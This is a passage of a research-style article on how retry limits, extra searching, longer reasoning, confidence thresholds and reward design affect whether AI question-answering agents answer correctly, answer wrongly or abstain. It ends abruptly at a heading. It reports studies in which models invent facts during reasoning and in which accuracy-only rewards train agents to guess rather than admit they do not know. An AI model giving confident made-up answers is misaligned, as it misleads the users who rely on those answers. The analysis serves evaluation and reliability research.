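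Abstaining adds neither right nor wrong answers. In the thousand-question example, 143 questions remain after five attempts. Abstaining would be the correct response to 44 of them and a missed answer to the other 99. A user who sees only "I don't know" can't tell which case applies.

A more useful reply might be: "I searched the documents, chat messages and meeting transcripts. I found the requirements document, but no record that anyone reviewed it." An employee who knows that the team reviews documents by email would then know to look there. This reply can also be wrong, so the list of places searched should come from the system's log rather than be generated by the model.

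*PassiveQA* (2026) describes a system that works partly this way. Before the model writes a refusal, the system uses fixed rules to choose the reason: the question is too vague, the material covers the topic but doesn't connect to the question, or the required information is missing. The model then explains that reason to the user. If its reply is shorter than 20 characters, the system replaces it with a standard message giving the same reason.

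After a retry loop, the agent could also report whether its five attempts found nothing or found different names, all of which the judge rejected. Finding nothing is some evidence that the answer isn't there, while finding different names suggests that a person or a stronger model might find it.

### When an answer is still worth giving

Answering anyway is easiest to justify when users can check an answer quickly and a wrong one does them little harm. Someone looking for a link to a product demonstration can open it and see in seconds whether it is the right one, so a doubtful link may be better than no answer. At the example's rate of 20 right answers to 123 wrong ones, answering is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about a sixth as much harm as a right one does good. That is plausible for links, but hardly for medical or financial questions.

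It also has to be realistic to expect users to check the answer. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a web-search agent failed on 63 difficult questions. It openly declined 33 and named the wrong person, place or work for the other 30, citing at least one source each time. The wrong answers matched some of the clues in the question, so a user who opened the source and found one clue confirmed might well stop there. If a fallback does answer, labeling the answer as unchecked or as having failed the usual check would at least give the user a reason to look further.

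The fallback can also vary with the type of question. The Salesforce retriever beat the agent on content questions, so it is a reasonable last resort for those. It scored zero on customer questions, so using it there risks a wrong answer with almost no chance of a right one. For those questions, the system would do better to abstain or ask a person.

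## Does searching or thinking longer within one attempt have the same effect?

Instead of allowing more attempts, a developer can let the agent search more often or think longer before it responds. This also eliminates some correct abstentions, even though an honest "not found" is never sent back for another try. The effect is less consistent than the retry results might suggest. When the documents contain the answer, the extra searching or thinking can reduce the number of wrong answers.

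### More searches

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They matched the two halves for length and meaning, so the unanswerable "How many eggs do tigers lay?" has the answerable counterpart "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?". Other unanswerable questions ask about the future (who won the 2030 World Cup) or leave out a detail (the capital of Georgia, which is both a country and an American state). A model gets credit on unanswerable questions for declining to answer, pointing out the problem or asking what the user meant.

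In one experiment, researchers raised o4-mini's search limit in steps from 0 to 19. The rate of right answers jumped with the first search and levelled off at about 7, while the rate of correct abstentions kept falling, from 52.3% with no search to 46.3% with up to 19. The published average of these two rates implies that right answers rose from 62.5% to 73.8% over the same range. That average peaked at 60.85% with a limit of 3 searches and fell to 60.05% by 19, while the cost of each correct response nearly doubled.

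A fall of six points on about 600 questions is barely statistically significant by a simple test. The experiment may also exaggerate the effect of a higher limit in practice, because the model evidently searched far more in it than in the paper's main comparison. With a limit of nine searches, the model used the equivalent of about 7,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per correct response. In the main comparison, with a limit of ten, it used about 1,000 and averaged 0.41 searches on the questions it handled correctly.

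The main comparison covers nine models with and without search. On average, search raised right answers from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered correct abstentions from 54.7% to 47.7%, changes of 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points. Xie and colleagues describe these as changes of 24.0% and 12.8%, but those figures are relative to the rates without search.

The typical loss was smaller than seven points. Without search, the nine models' individual figures average 53.6%, not 54.7%, so the fall is 5.9 points. Nearly two thirds of that comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose correct abstentions dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Across the other eight models, correct abstentions fell by an average of 2.5 points, while right answers rose by 12.6 points. The size of their losses also depended on what was wrong with the question.

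| Unanswerable questions, average of eight models | Abstained without search | Abstained with search |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown (the 2030 World Cup) | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise (the tiger's eggs) | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Missing detail (the capital of Georgia) | 27.1% | 23.2% |

Search did no harm when the answer was simply unknown. A question about who reviewed a document that nobody reviewed has a false premise, like the question about a tiger's eggs.

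Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high made even less difference. Right answers rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, and correct abstentions fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, which is about seven questions. The cost of each correct response nearly tripled. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning encourages needless searching, but changes this small could easily be due to chance.

### What the searches bring back

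Most documents record what is known, and few record that a question has no answer. In the over-searching study, only 13–22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions cast doubt on the question. Six models abstained 89–99% of the time when a search returned only such documents, but 16–20% of the time when it returned only documents that seemed to support an answer.

Part of this gap may come from the questions themselves, because models may already recognise the mistakes that an encyclopedia corrects. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question to the collection, each casting doubt on the question, correct abstentions rose by only 3.6 points. The search tool may have ranked many of these documents too low for the models to see.

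A search tool can also report that it has no answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests this on unanswerable questions. When the tool returned a one-line refusal with a reason, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-8B abstained 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 29.2% when it returned the usual passages with a mild warning. Search-R1, a model trained to search, abstained less than 1% of the time even after refusals. It searched more and then answered, and in 72% of these wrong runs its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned.

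Stopping too early also causes errors. *EchoSpec* (2026) describes agents whose search results fill up with pages that repeat the same claim. The share of runs that reached the primary evidence fell from 53–72% with one such page to 20–31% with eight, because the agents stopped searching sooner.

### Thinking longer from memory

Thinking brings in no new documents, so its effects are easiest to see when a model answers from memory. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models this way on three sets of questions, including 800 from SimpleQA. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know". Depending on the model, they lengthened the thinking by raising an effort setting, by allowing more tokens, or by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about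 to stop.

For most models, right answers barely increased. Wrong answers, as a share of all SimpleQA questions, rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

By contrast, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points when Grok-3 mini, a small model from xAI, thought longer, mainly because it abstained more. Of the wrong answers that disappeared, 93.1% became abstentions and only 6.9% became correct answers. Whether wrong answers rose or fell, longer thinking changed how often a model answered much more than it changed what the model could recall.

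Some of the early abstentions happened because the model ran out of tokens, not because it had weighed whether to answer. When Zhao, Hooi and Ng gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 256 tokens to work out the size of a bail bond, it ran out before finishing and answered "I don't know". With 512 tokens, it finished and gave a wrong amount.

A little thinking often helps a lot. With almost no thinking, GPT-5 got 20.1% of the SimpleQA questions right and 24.5% wrong. At low effort, it got 41.4% right and 14.9% wrong. At higher effort, wrong answers rose by nine points, back to roughly the level seen with almost no thinking.

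*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the early gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it named him after listing the earlier kings. Extra computation helped even without useful content. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens of this filler.

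A model can also recall false facts as it reasons. In the same study, reasoning that contained an invented fact led to a right answer 26.4% of the time, compared with 41.4% when every fact was correct. Question difficulty explains some of that difference, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared runs on the same question.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng see something like confirmation bias in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b. In one example, the model was asked when a researcher had received an honour. Its reasoning started with "maybe in 2005", added invented supporting details, and then reached "fairly sure". They also found that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% at high effort.

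That second finding is weaker than it looks. The reasoning at high effort was more than eight times as long, so 17.2% of the way through is probably later in absolute terms, after roughly three times as many tokens. The figures do show that most of the extra thinking came after the wrong answer had appeared. It is harder to establish from transcripts whether the repetition caused the model's confidence.

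### Why thinking can't supply a missing fact

Zhao, Hooi and Ng also give a mathematical reason for the small gains. They consider facts that nobody could work out from anything else, such as a stranger's birthday. Let A be the right answer, M the trained model and R its final response. If the model has no access to outside sources, the response can depend on the right answer only through what training left in the model. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then gives:

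I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

Here I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. However long the model thinks, its response can't reveal more about the birthday than the model already contained. If there are m equally likely answers, a second standard result puts a floor under the failure rate:

chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

If the model knows nothing about a birthday, I(A; M) is zero and m is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time however long it thinks, counting abstentions as failures. This bound is loose, since blind guessing would fail 99.7% of the time.

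The theorem also covers repeated attempts, as long as the same model writes and judges the answers from memory. It doesn't cover a judge that reads the source documents or uses a different model, because either can bring in information the agent lacks.

The theorem also doesn't predict more wrong answers. A model with no information about the birthday could think for an hour and still decline to answer. Wrong answers increase only if the model also becomes more likely to answer, and that part of the argument depends on the experiments.

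When the model can look things up, the limit no longer applies. Zhao, Hooi and Ng gave GPT-5 mini 200 hard research questions from BrowseComp-Plus. With a search tool, more thinking raised right answers from 41.2% to 53.0% of questions and cut wrong ones from 16.6% to 8.0%, so the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 29% to 13%. Without the tool, nearly twenty times as much thinking left the share of questions answered correctly unchanged and raised the share answered wrongly by more than ten percentage points. Nandula's study of company filings, which gave the model the page containing the figure, also found fewer wrong answers with reasoning.

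Results from current models suggest that raising the effort setting makes little difference to recall. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 77% right at high effort and 79% at maximum effort. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, rises from 64 to 67, so wrong answers stay at about 12–13% of all questions. On an earlier version of the test, *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra scores 44 at high effort and 43 at the next higher setting. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with and without extended thinking and finds a negligible difference on questions that test how they handle uncertainty.

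### Thinking longer with a confidence threshold

A system can also let the model think and then withhold any answer in which the model's confidence is too low. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) tested this with two 32-billion-parameter models on 30 competition mathematics problems. It measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to the digits of its answer, and it varied the length of the model's thinking from 500 to 8,000 tokens.

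With no threshold, the models answered every problem, and accuracy rose with more thinking. DeepSeek's R1-32B also became more confident in its right answers, which made them easier to tell from its wrong ones. The other model, s1-32B, separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

With a threshold of 0.95, a short period of thinking produced few answers, but nearly all were right. More thinking produced more answers, and a smaller share were right. This resembles the thousand-question example, with confidence in place of the judge. Jurayj and colleagues point out that a lower share doesn't necessarily mean worse performance, since the model is also answering more problems. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, the high threshold greatly improved both models' scores.

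The experiment has only 30 problems. If a model answers ten of them, a single mistake changes its accuracy on those ten by ten percentage points. A developer could set a threshold for when a model should stop trying, but these results don't show what that threshold should be for questions about documents.

### Which results really conflict?

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, asked models about things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", so any definite answer is an invention. They tested gpt-oss-20b, the model whose wrong answers rose steeply in the SimpleQA experiment. For questions about when made-up terms originated, it invented an answer 55.0% of the time at low effort and 30.5% at medium effort.

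| Study | Source of the answer | Unanswerable questions | Effect of more searching or thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Search | Half | More right answers, fewer correct abstentions |
| Zhao, Hooi and Ng | Memory | None | Few extra right answers; wrong ones up in several models, down in two |
| Zhao, Hooi and Ng | Search | None | More right answers, fewer wrong ones |
| Jurayj and colleagues | Calculation | None | More right answers, and more confidence in them |
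| Jung and Gonen | Memory | All | Fewer inventions |

The two findings on search are compatible because every question in BrowseComp-Plus has an answer, so a longer search had something to find. When a question is unanswerable, a longer search can only find more material that looks relevant but doesn't answer it. A test with only answerable questions therefore can't measure this harm.

The mathematics results are also consistent with the memory results. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a model can check its steps, whereas a model trying to recall a date has nothing to check it against. A model that must always answer also can't replace abstentions with wrong answers, so every extra right answer means one fewer wrong one. The harm that Zhao, Hooi and Ng measured can appear only when the model is free to decline.

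The findings about confidence come closer to a real disagreement. Longer thinking made R1-32B more confident when it was right, while gpt-oss-20b's reasoning led it to express more certainty about a wrong date. Both can be true, since the first result comes from token probabilities in mathematics and the second from the wording of recalled facts. But a confidence threshold that works for calculations may not catch wrongly recalled facts.

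The results for gpt-oss-20b do conflict. The difference in questions may explain part of this, because the model may have partial information about an obscure real person but has none about a made-up term. The instructions may also have mattered, since Zhao, Hooi and Ng invited the model to decline. Another possible factor is the length limit, which the model often exceeded at medium effort. Jung and Gonen counted only finished responses, so if the unfinished ones would have ended with made-up information, the improvement is smaller than it seems.

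### One long attempt or several judged ones

No study appears to have compared one long attempt with several judged attempts using the same amount of computation. The nearest comparison comes from Zhao, Hooi and Ng, who also had models answer each question from memory up to fifteen times and took a vote. Voting reduced wrong answers for all five models, mainly because "I don't know" won the vote more often. For GPT-5 mini, it cut wrong answers by 8 points, whereas longer thinking had added more than 15 on SimpleQA.

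Thinking longer within one attempt may turn an "I don't know" into a guess, but the model can still abstain at the end. In a retry loop, a judge that requires an answer would reject that abstention and trigger another attempt.

A long attempt also keeps everything it has found. In the Lantern example, the agent had to find Tom Okafor's chat thread again on its third attempt, and a longer first attempt could have built on it. But a long attempt keeps its earlier mistakes too. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tests what happens when the conversation already contains a confident answer from the assistant. When the evidence was inconclusive, abstention fell by 31.9 points for a Gemma model and by 6.7 for a gpt-oss model. A retry avoids this if it starts from scratch instead of resuming the earlier conversation.

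Raising a search limit may have no effect if the agent stops well before reaching it, as the Salesforce agent did. A judge's rejection forces the agent to keep working, which is useful if it gave up too soon but harmful if there was nothing to find.

The losses in the two experiments were similar. GPT-4o lost 17% of its correct abstentions when given nineteen extra attempts, and o4-mini lost 11% when it went from no searches to nineteen. The models and questions were too different to tell whether extra attempts or extra searches are safer.

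How often an agent's answers are judged may matter more than how much work it does. In the thousand-question example, allowing five attempts at an unanswerable question instead of one raises the chance that the judge accepts a made-up answer from 15% to 56%. A single long attempt is judged only once, so to match that increase, the extra thinking or searching would have to make a made-up answer nearly four times as likely to be produced and accepted. That could happen with a model such as gpt-oss-20b, but the 2.5-point loss across the eight search models suggests it would be unusual. If the documents probably contain the answer, it therefore seems better to lengthen the attempt before adding another.

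## How many attempts should an agent get?

The answer depends mainly on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If a share p of the answers accepted on a given attempt are right, those answers are worth p − L(1 − p) points each on average. That is positive only if

p > L / (1 + L)

So another attempt raises the total score only if more than 50% of the answers it adds are correct when L = 1, 67% when L = 2, 80% when L = 4 and 89% when L = 8. In the thousand-question example, 86% of the answers from the first attempt are correct, followed by 74%, 59% and 47% of those added by the next three. The table gives the total score for each limit on attempts, ignoring the computation used.

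| Attempt budget | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 375 | 300 | 150 | −150 |
| 2 | 579 | 460 | 341 | 102 | −375 |
| 3 | 624 | 473 | 322 | 20 | −585 |
| 5 | 660 | 464 | 267 | −125 | −911 |
| 20 | 708 | 424 | 139 | −429 | −1,567 |

The best number of attempts is three for L = 1, two for L = 2 and one for L = 4. For L = 8 even the first attempt loses points, so the system should always abstain. For L = 0 there is no limit. Choosing five attempts instead of the best number lowers the score by only 9 points when L = 1, but when L = 4 it turns a gain of 150 points into a loss of 125.

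The same arithmetic applies to real retries. In Nandula's study of company filings, one retry added 204 right answers and 79 wrong ones to the answerable questions, so it was worthwhile if L was below about 2.6. In the Salesforce experiment, by the rough conversion used earlier, going from one attempt to five added about 30 right answers and lost 17 correct abstentions, which is worthwhile only if L is below about 1.8. For going from five to twenty, the limit is about 0.35. Both Salesforce limits are probably too high, because they leave out any new wrong answers to answerable questions.

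Checking one attempt at a time is safe only if the share of new answers that are right keeps falling with each attempt. That isn't true in the earlier example with 100 tempting questions and 100 obscure ones. With L = 2, the system loses 20 points on the first attempt, so a developer checking one attempt at a time would stop there. With twenty attempts, the system gains about 55 points, because most of the later answers are right. Developers should therefore compare total scores across different retry limits.

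If the fallback earns an average of V points per question instead of 0, the agent's answer has to have an expected score above V, so the threshold becomes (L + V) / (1 + L). With L = 2 and a human expert worth 0.7 points after the cost of their time, the threshold rises from 67% to 90%. The penalty can also differ between types of wrong answer. Abdaljalil and colleagues penalize endorsing an unsupported scientific claim more than rejecting a sound one.

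### Why accuracy scores favour more attempts

A benchmark that scores only accuracy sets L to zero. If the fallback abstains, extra attempts can then gain points but never lose them, so the largest budget always looks best. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about single answers, that accuracy scores reward guessing.

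Giving credit for correct abstentions on unanswerable questions is of limited help, because a wrong answer to an answerable question still scores no lower than an abstention. In the thousand-question example, the score with this credit peaks at twelve attempts.

The usual remedy is to penalise wrong answers openly. In its 2025 preprint, OpenAI proposed telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is the rule above solved for L. The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) award 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which leads to the same decisions.

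*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) scored three commercial document-answering products with L = 4. Each product answered 1,000 factual questions three times from the same uploaded documents. The documents didn't contain the answers to 18 of the questions, and any answer to those counted as wrong, even if true.

| Product | Accuracy | Answered when the documents lacked the answer | Score per question, L = 4 |
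|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini RAG | 96.8% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| OpenAI RAG | 94.8% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 86.6% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

Gemini's product leads on accuracy and OpenAI's on the penalised score. CustomGPT.ai, which employs Do Rosario and colleagues, came last on both measures. But only 1.8% of the questions lacked an answer. If the figure were 10% and the products behaved the same way, the penalised scores would be roughly 0.72 for OpenAI, 0.65 for CustomGPT.ai and 0.40 for Gemini.

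### Measuring the curve on a real system

To apply the rule, a developer needs to know what share of accepted answers are correct at each attempt number. The first step is to run the system on a sample of real questions with a high limit, say ten attempts, and log the attempt on which the judge accepted each answer. This run also provides the data for every lower limit, because a limit of three would keep only the answers accepted on the first three attempts.

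This shortcut fails if the agent knows its limit. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) told agents they had eight actions. When the search tool was broken, the smaller models gave 51–79% of their answers on the last action. When the limit was sixteen, they waited until the sixteenth action.

The next step is to grade the accepted answers against the truth. Late answers are scarce; in the thousand-question example, the judge accepts only 47 on the fourth attempt. A hundred graded answers give a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and getting that many from the fourth attempt would take about 2,100 questions. It makes sense to grade every late answer but only a sample of the early ones, then weight the sample to represent all the early answers when computing totals.

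The grader must not miss the same kinds of errors as the judge, or it will pass the same wrong answers. Simple text matching instead rejects some correct answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared automatic graders with carefully checked labels on 240 replies. A language model agreed with 97.1% of the labels, while a text-matching program agreed with 83.8%.

Fitting a formula can reduce grading. Iyengar estimates how question difficulty and the judge's errors vary from a labelled pilot, typically with 8 to 64 responses per task, and then predicts the result of each way to use a computing budget. On new tasks, the chosen plan came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. Iyengar counts an abstention as a failure, so a developer who cares about wrong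 answers would have to add a penalty for them before using the method to set a retry limit.

The sample also needs a realistic proportion of unanswerable questions. That proportion can't be inferred from how often the system abstains, so a person has to estimate it by researching a random selection of questions. The table shows the best budget for different proportions of unanswerable questions. The rest of the example is unchanged, with twice as many easy questions as hard ones.

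| Unanswerable questions | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No limit | 3 | 2 |
| 5% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A developer who tunes the retry limit on a benchmark with no unanswerable questions will set it too high. Tuning on a benchmark where half the questions are unanswerable will make the limit too low for most workplaces, except those where half of the real questions also have no answer.

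### Stopping rules that adapt to the question

A fixed budget sets the same limit on attempts for every question. If the system in the example could recognise the easy questions and answer only those, it would score 480 with L = 2, compared with 341 for the best fixed budget. With L = 8, it would score 240 instead of 0. A rule that adapts to what happens on each attempt can capture part of this gain.

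One option is a judge that becomes stricter with each attempt. *Odds Law* (2026) also shows that the judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Suppose L = 2 and the judge accepts 90% of right answers. If 60% of the agent's first answers are right, the first attempt is worthwhile as long as the judge accepts no more than about two thirds of the wrong ones. If only 20% of its fourth answers are right, that limit falls to about 11%.

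*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives a rule for accepting answers that limits the total risk of accepting a wrong one. The developer sets that limit, such as 10%, and divides it among the attempts. The developer then uses labelled logs of past runs to build an evidence score that averages at most 1 for wrong answers, so a wrong answer has at most a 5% chance of scoring 20 or more. If the first attempt gets half of the total risk, or 5%, its answer needs a score of at least 20. If each later attempt gets half as much risk as the one before, the required scores are 40, 80 and so on. The total risk stays below 10% however many attempts the agent makes, even if it learns from the judge's feedback.

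The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions. A system that answers one question in five and gets half of those wrong would still satisfy it. The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the logged ones. Hegazy and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and protein design, so its value for document questions is unknown.

Evidence suggests that errors build up when the standard for accepting answers stays the same. Jin and colleagues tested six small medical-image models over five rounds, giving each model feedback from a fresh judge after every round. By the fifth round, a judge had wrongly accepted an answer at least once in 75.9% to 98.5% of the cases that began with a wrong answer. Final accuracy fell for five of the six models.

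Disagreement between attempts is another signal to stop. Suppose an agent gives the right name on 30% of its attempts, one of ten equally likely wrong names on 50%, and no answer on the rest. If it makes one attempt and answers, the answer is right 38% of the time. If two independent attempts give the same name, that name is right 78% of the time. But if all the wrong answers come from one outdated document and give the same name, two matching answers are right only 26% of the time. Stopping when attempts disagree therefore helps when the wrong answers vary, but it doesn't catch a mistake that the agent repeats.

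The system can also stop when searches bring back nothing new. Zhang and colleagues tested this within single attempts by making a search tool return irrelevant paragraphs. Agents called these results useless 97–100% of the time, yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Writing a stopping rule into the prompt only partly worked. When the surrounding program made agents answer after five useless results, success across a mix of working and failing tools rose from 50.1% to 59.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 63.2% to 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.

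That rule stops the search at a sensible point, but it then makes the agent answer from memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of the 284 questions it answered this way, or 40%. By the break-even formula, answering at that accuracy is better than abstaining only if L is below about 0.7. For the small models, which were right 15–17% of the time, L would have to be below about 0.2. For most uses, it would be better to keep the stopping rule but have the agent abstain.

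Some systems combine a retry limit with a check on progress. In *Code-on-Graph*, by Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), a model writes programs to query a database of facts, and an evaluator decides after each subtask whether the system needs another. If a program still fails at the retry limit, the system returns its latest successful candidate. But the system counts an empty result as a failure, so it tries again even when the correct result is that nothing matches.

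Loops that revise one answer need a different rule, because a revision can spoil a right answer. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, compare the chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer with the chance that it damages a right one. Another round pays only if the probability that the current answer is right is below

fix rate / (fix rate + damage rate)

In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 answers, 473 of them wrong. Retrying fixed 58 of the wrong answers and spoiled 50 of the 67 right ones. At these rates, retrying produces a net gain only if fewer than 14% of the flagged answers were already right. The share was 12%, so retrying helped only slightly. With L = 1, the net gain of eight right answers is worth 16 points, whereas withholding all 540 answers would have been worth 406.

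On a stress test built from school mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues' rule produced a share of right answers 60.6 percentage points higher than five compulsory rounds of revision did, and it used 0.72 rounds on average. The difference is large mostly because compulsory revision can be so harmful. The rule becomes unreliable if the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, because a small error in the estimates can then make it continue when it should stop. In that case, Wu and colleagues suggest keeping the current answer unless the judge rates a new one clearly higher.

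### Confidence thresholds

*BrowseConf*, by Ou, Li and colleagues (2025), is the closest test of a confidence threshold in a retrying agent. Web-search agents rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 and started again if the rating was below a threshold, for up to ten attempts. If no answer reached the threshold, the system returned the one with the highest rating. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp, with the average number of attempts in brackets.

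| Method | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% (1) | 29.5% (1) |
| Vote over ten attempts | 47.5% (10) | 36.7% (10) |
| Retry until confident | 52.1% (3.76) | 41.3% (5.67) |
| Retry until confident, avoiding earlier answers | 54.5% (3.87) | 41.8% (5.72) |

The threshold gave better results than voting and used at most about half as many attempts. But voting was slightly better for DeepSeek-V3.1 on a Chinese version of the test.

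Ou and colleagues told the agents to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one, so the experiment shows how to save attempts when L = 0. With L = 1, if every answer that wasn't right was wrong, the basic retry method would score about +4 per 100 questions for gpt-oss-120b and −17 for DeepSeek-V3.1. DeepSeek-V3.1 would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

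The agents were also badly calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. When these agents reported 90–94% confidence, they were right at most 53% of the time. If a developer required 90% confidence because L = 9, the answers released in that range would be accurate enough only for an L of about 1.1.

Poorly calibrated confidence can still be useful if higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. In this study, accuracy was near zero for answers below 70% confidence and more than twice the average for those above 95%. The developer can grade past answers, find the confidence level above which enough are right, and use that level as the threshold instead of the nominal one.

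Such a correction may not work on other questions. Terven and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether answers from Qwen3-14B were right, and compared it with a filter based on Qwen3-14B's own corrected confidence. They averaged results over thresholds of 65% and 85%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the trained model raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. When they applied the trained model unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches, 43% of the answers it accepted were wrong, and it scored worse than always abstaining.

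Removing evidence is another way to test a model's confidence. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) used a confidence threshold to cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate on questions about videos from 23.6% to 9.4%, while coverage fell from 98.7% to 63.7%. When the model received only a third of the video frames, its median confidence stayed at 0.9. Ortiz concludes that confidence doesn't track how much evidence the model has. That seems too strong, since the same threshold still gave an error rate of about 9%, at a lower coverage of 53.7%. But a developer who monitored only the median confidence would have missed the loss of evidence.

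The program should apply the threshold, because telling the model about it may have little effect. When Moon tested 12 versions of small open models at a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that restricted replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstentions by less than one percentage point. Four leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four still scored below a system that always abstains.

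### Computing cost and delay

Each attempt also takes time and money, even when it produces no answer. In the thousand-question example with L = 1, the third attempt runs on 302 questions and adds 45 right answers and 32 wrong ones. It is worth making only if one attempt costs less than about 4.5% of the value of a right answer. For the second attempt, the threshold is 18%.

The average number of attempts grows slowly, from 1.8 per question with a limit of three to 2.9 with a limit of twenty. Delay is uneven, though, because a few users wait through all twenty attempts. Running attempts in parallel shortens the wait, but the system then runs attempts that a sequential loop would have skipped.

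A system can also cut an attempt short. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small network to predict whether a model's final answer will be right, based on the model's internal activity as it writes. The system abstains once the predicted chance falls below the value of the fallback. Phi-3, a small model, got 16% of olympiad mathematics problems right when it answered all of them. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best other method.

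## Can agents learn to stop and say they do not know?

The thresholds and stopping rules in the previous section act on an agent from outside, but training can also make the agent itself more likely to abstain when it has found nothing. Three research groups published ways of doing this in 2026, and each method removed far more wrong answers than right ones.

### Why a guess can only gain

Developers usually train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model tries a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that earned more reward. A common reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including saying it does not know. An agent with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining.

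One widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and that one of eight attempts is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is 0.125, so the right answer gets an adjustment of +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. The adjustments add up to +0.25 for the six answers and −0.25 for the two abstentions. If no attempt is right, all the rewards are equal and nothing changes, so this reward never encourages the model to abstain.

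*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReSearch, a version that other researchers had trained to search with a reward for correctness, on 80 questions that each require several facts. Both were told they could reply "I don't know" if they couldn't solve a question. After training, abstentions fell from 18.75% to 3.65% (12 fewer questions), right answers rose from 41.25% to 51.25% (8 more), and wrong answers rose by 4. That is a good trade unless a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good. But all 80 questions had answers, so the comparison doesn't show how abstentions changed on unanswerable ones.

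The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers during training. Terven and colleagues tried this in an early experiment in which Qwen3-14B answered trivia questions from memory. Under a scoring rule that also penalized wrong answers, the model averaged 0.034 points per question after training with the penalty and −0.133 after training with the 1-or-0 reward.

The penalty has no effect, though, when every attempt in a group is an answer. Under the scoring rule of Terven and colleagues, raising the confidence threshold from 65% to 85% lowers the reward for every answer, right or wrong, by 0.2. The group's average falls by the same amount, so each attempt's reward relative to the average doesn't change. The model can learn that abstaining would have been better only from a group that contains an abstention. In their main experiment, three changes to the penalised training gave no consistent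 improvement, and the separate model that predicts whether an answer is right did better.

### Rewards for abstaining

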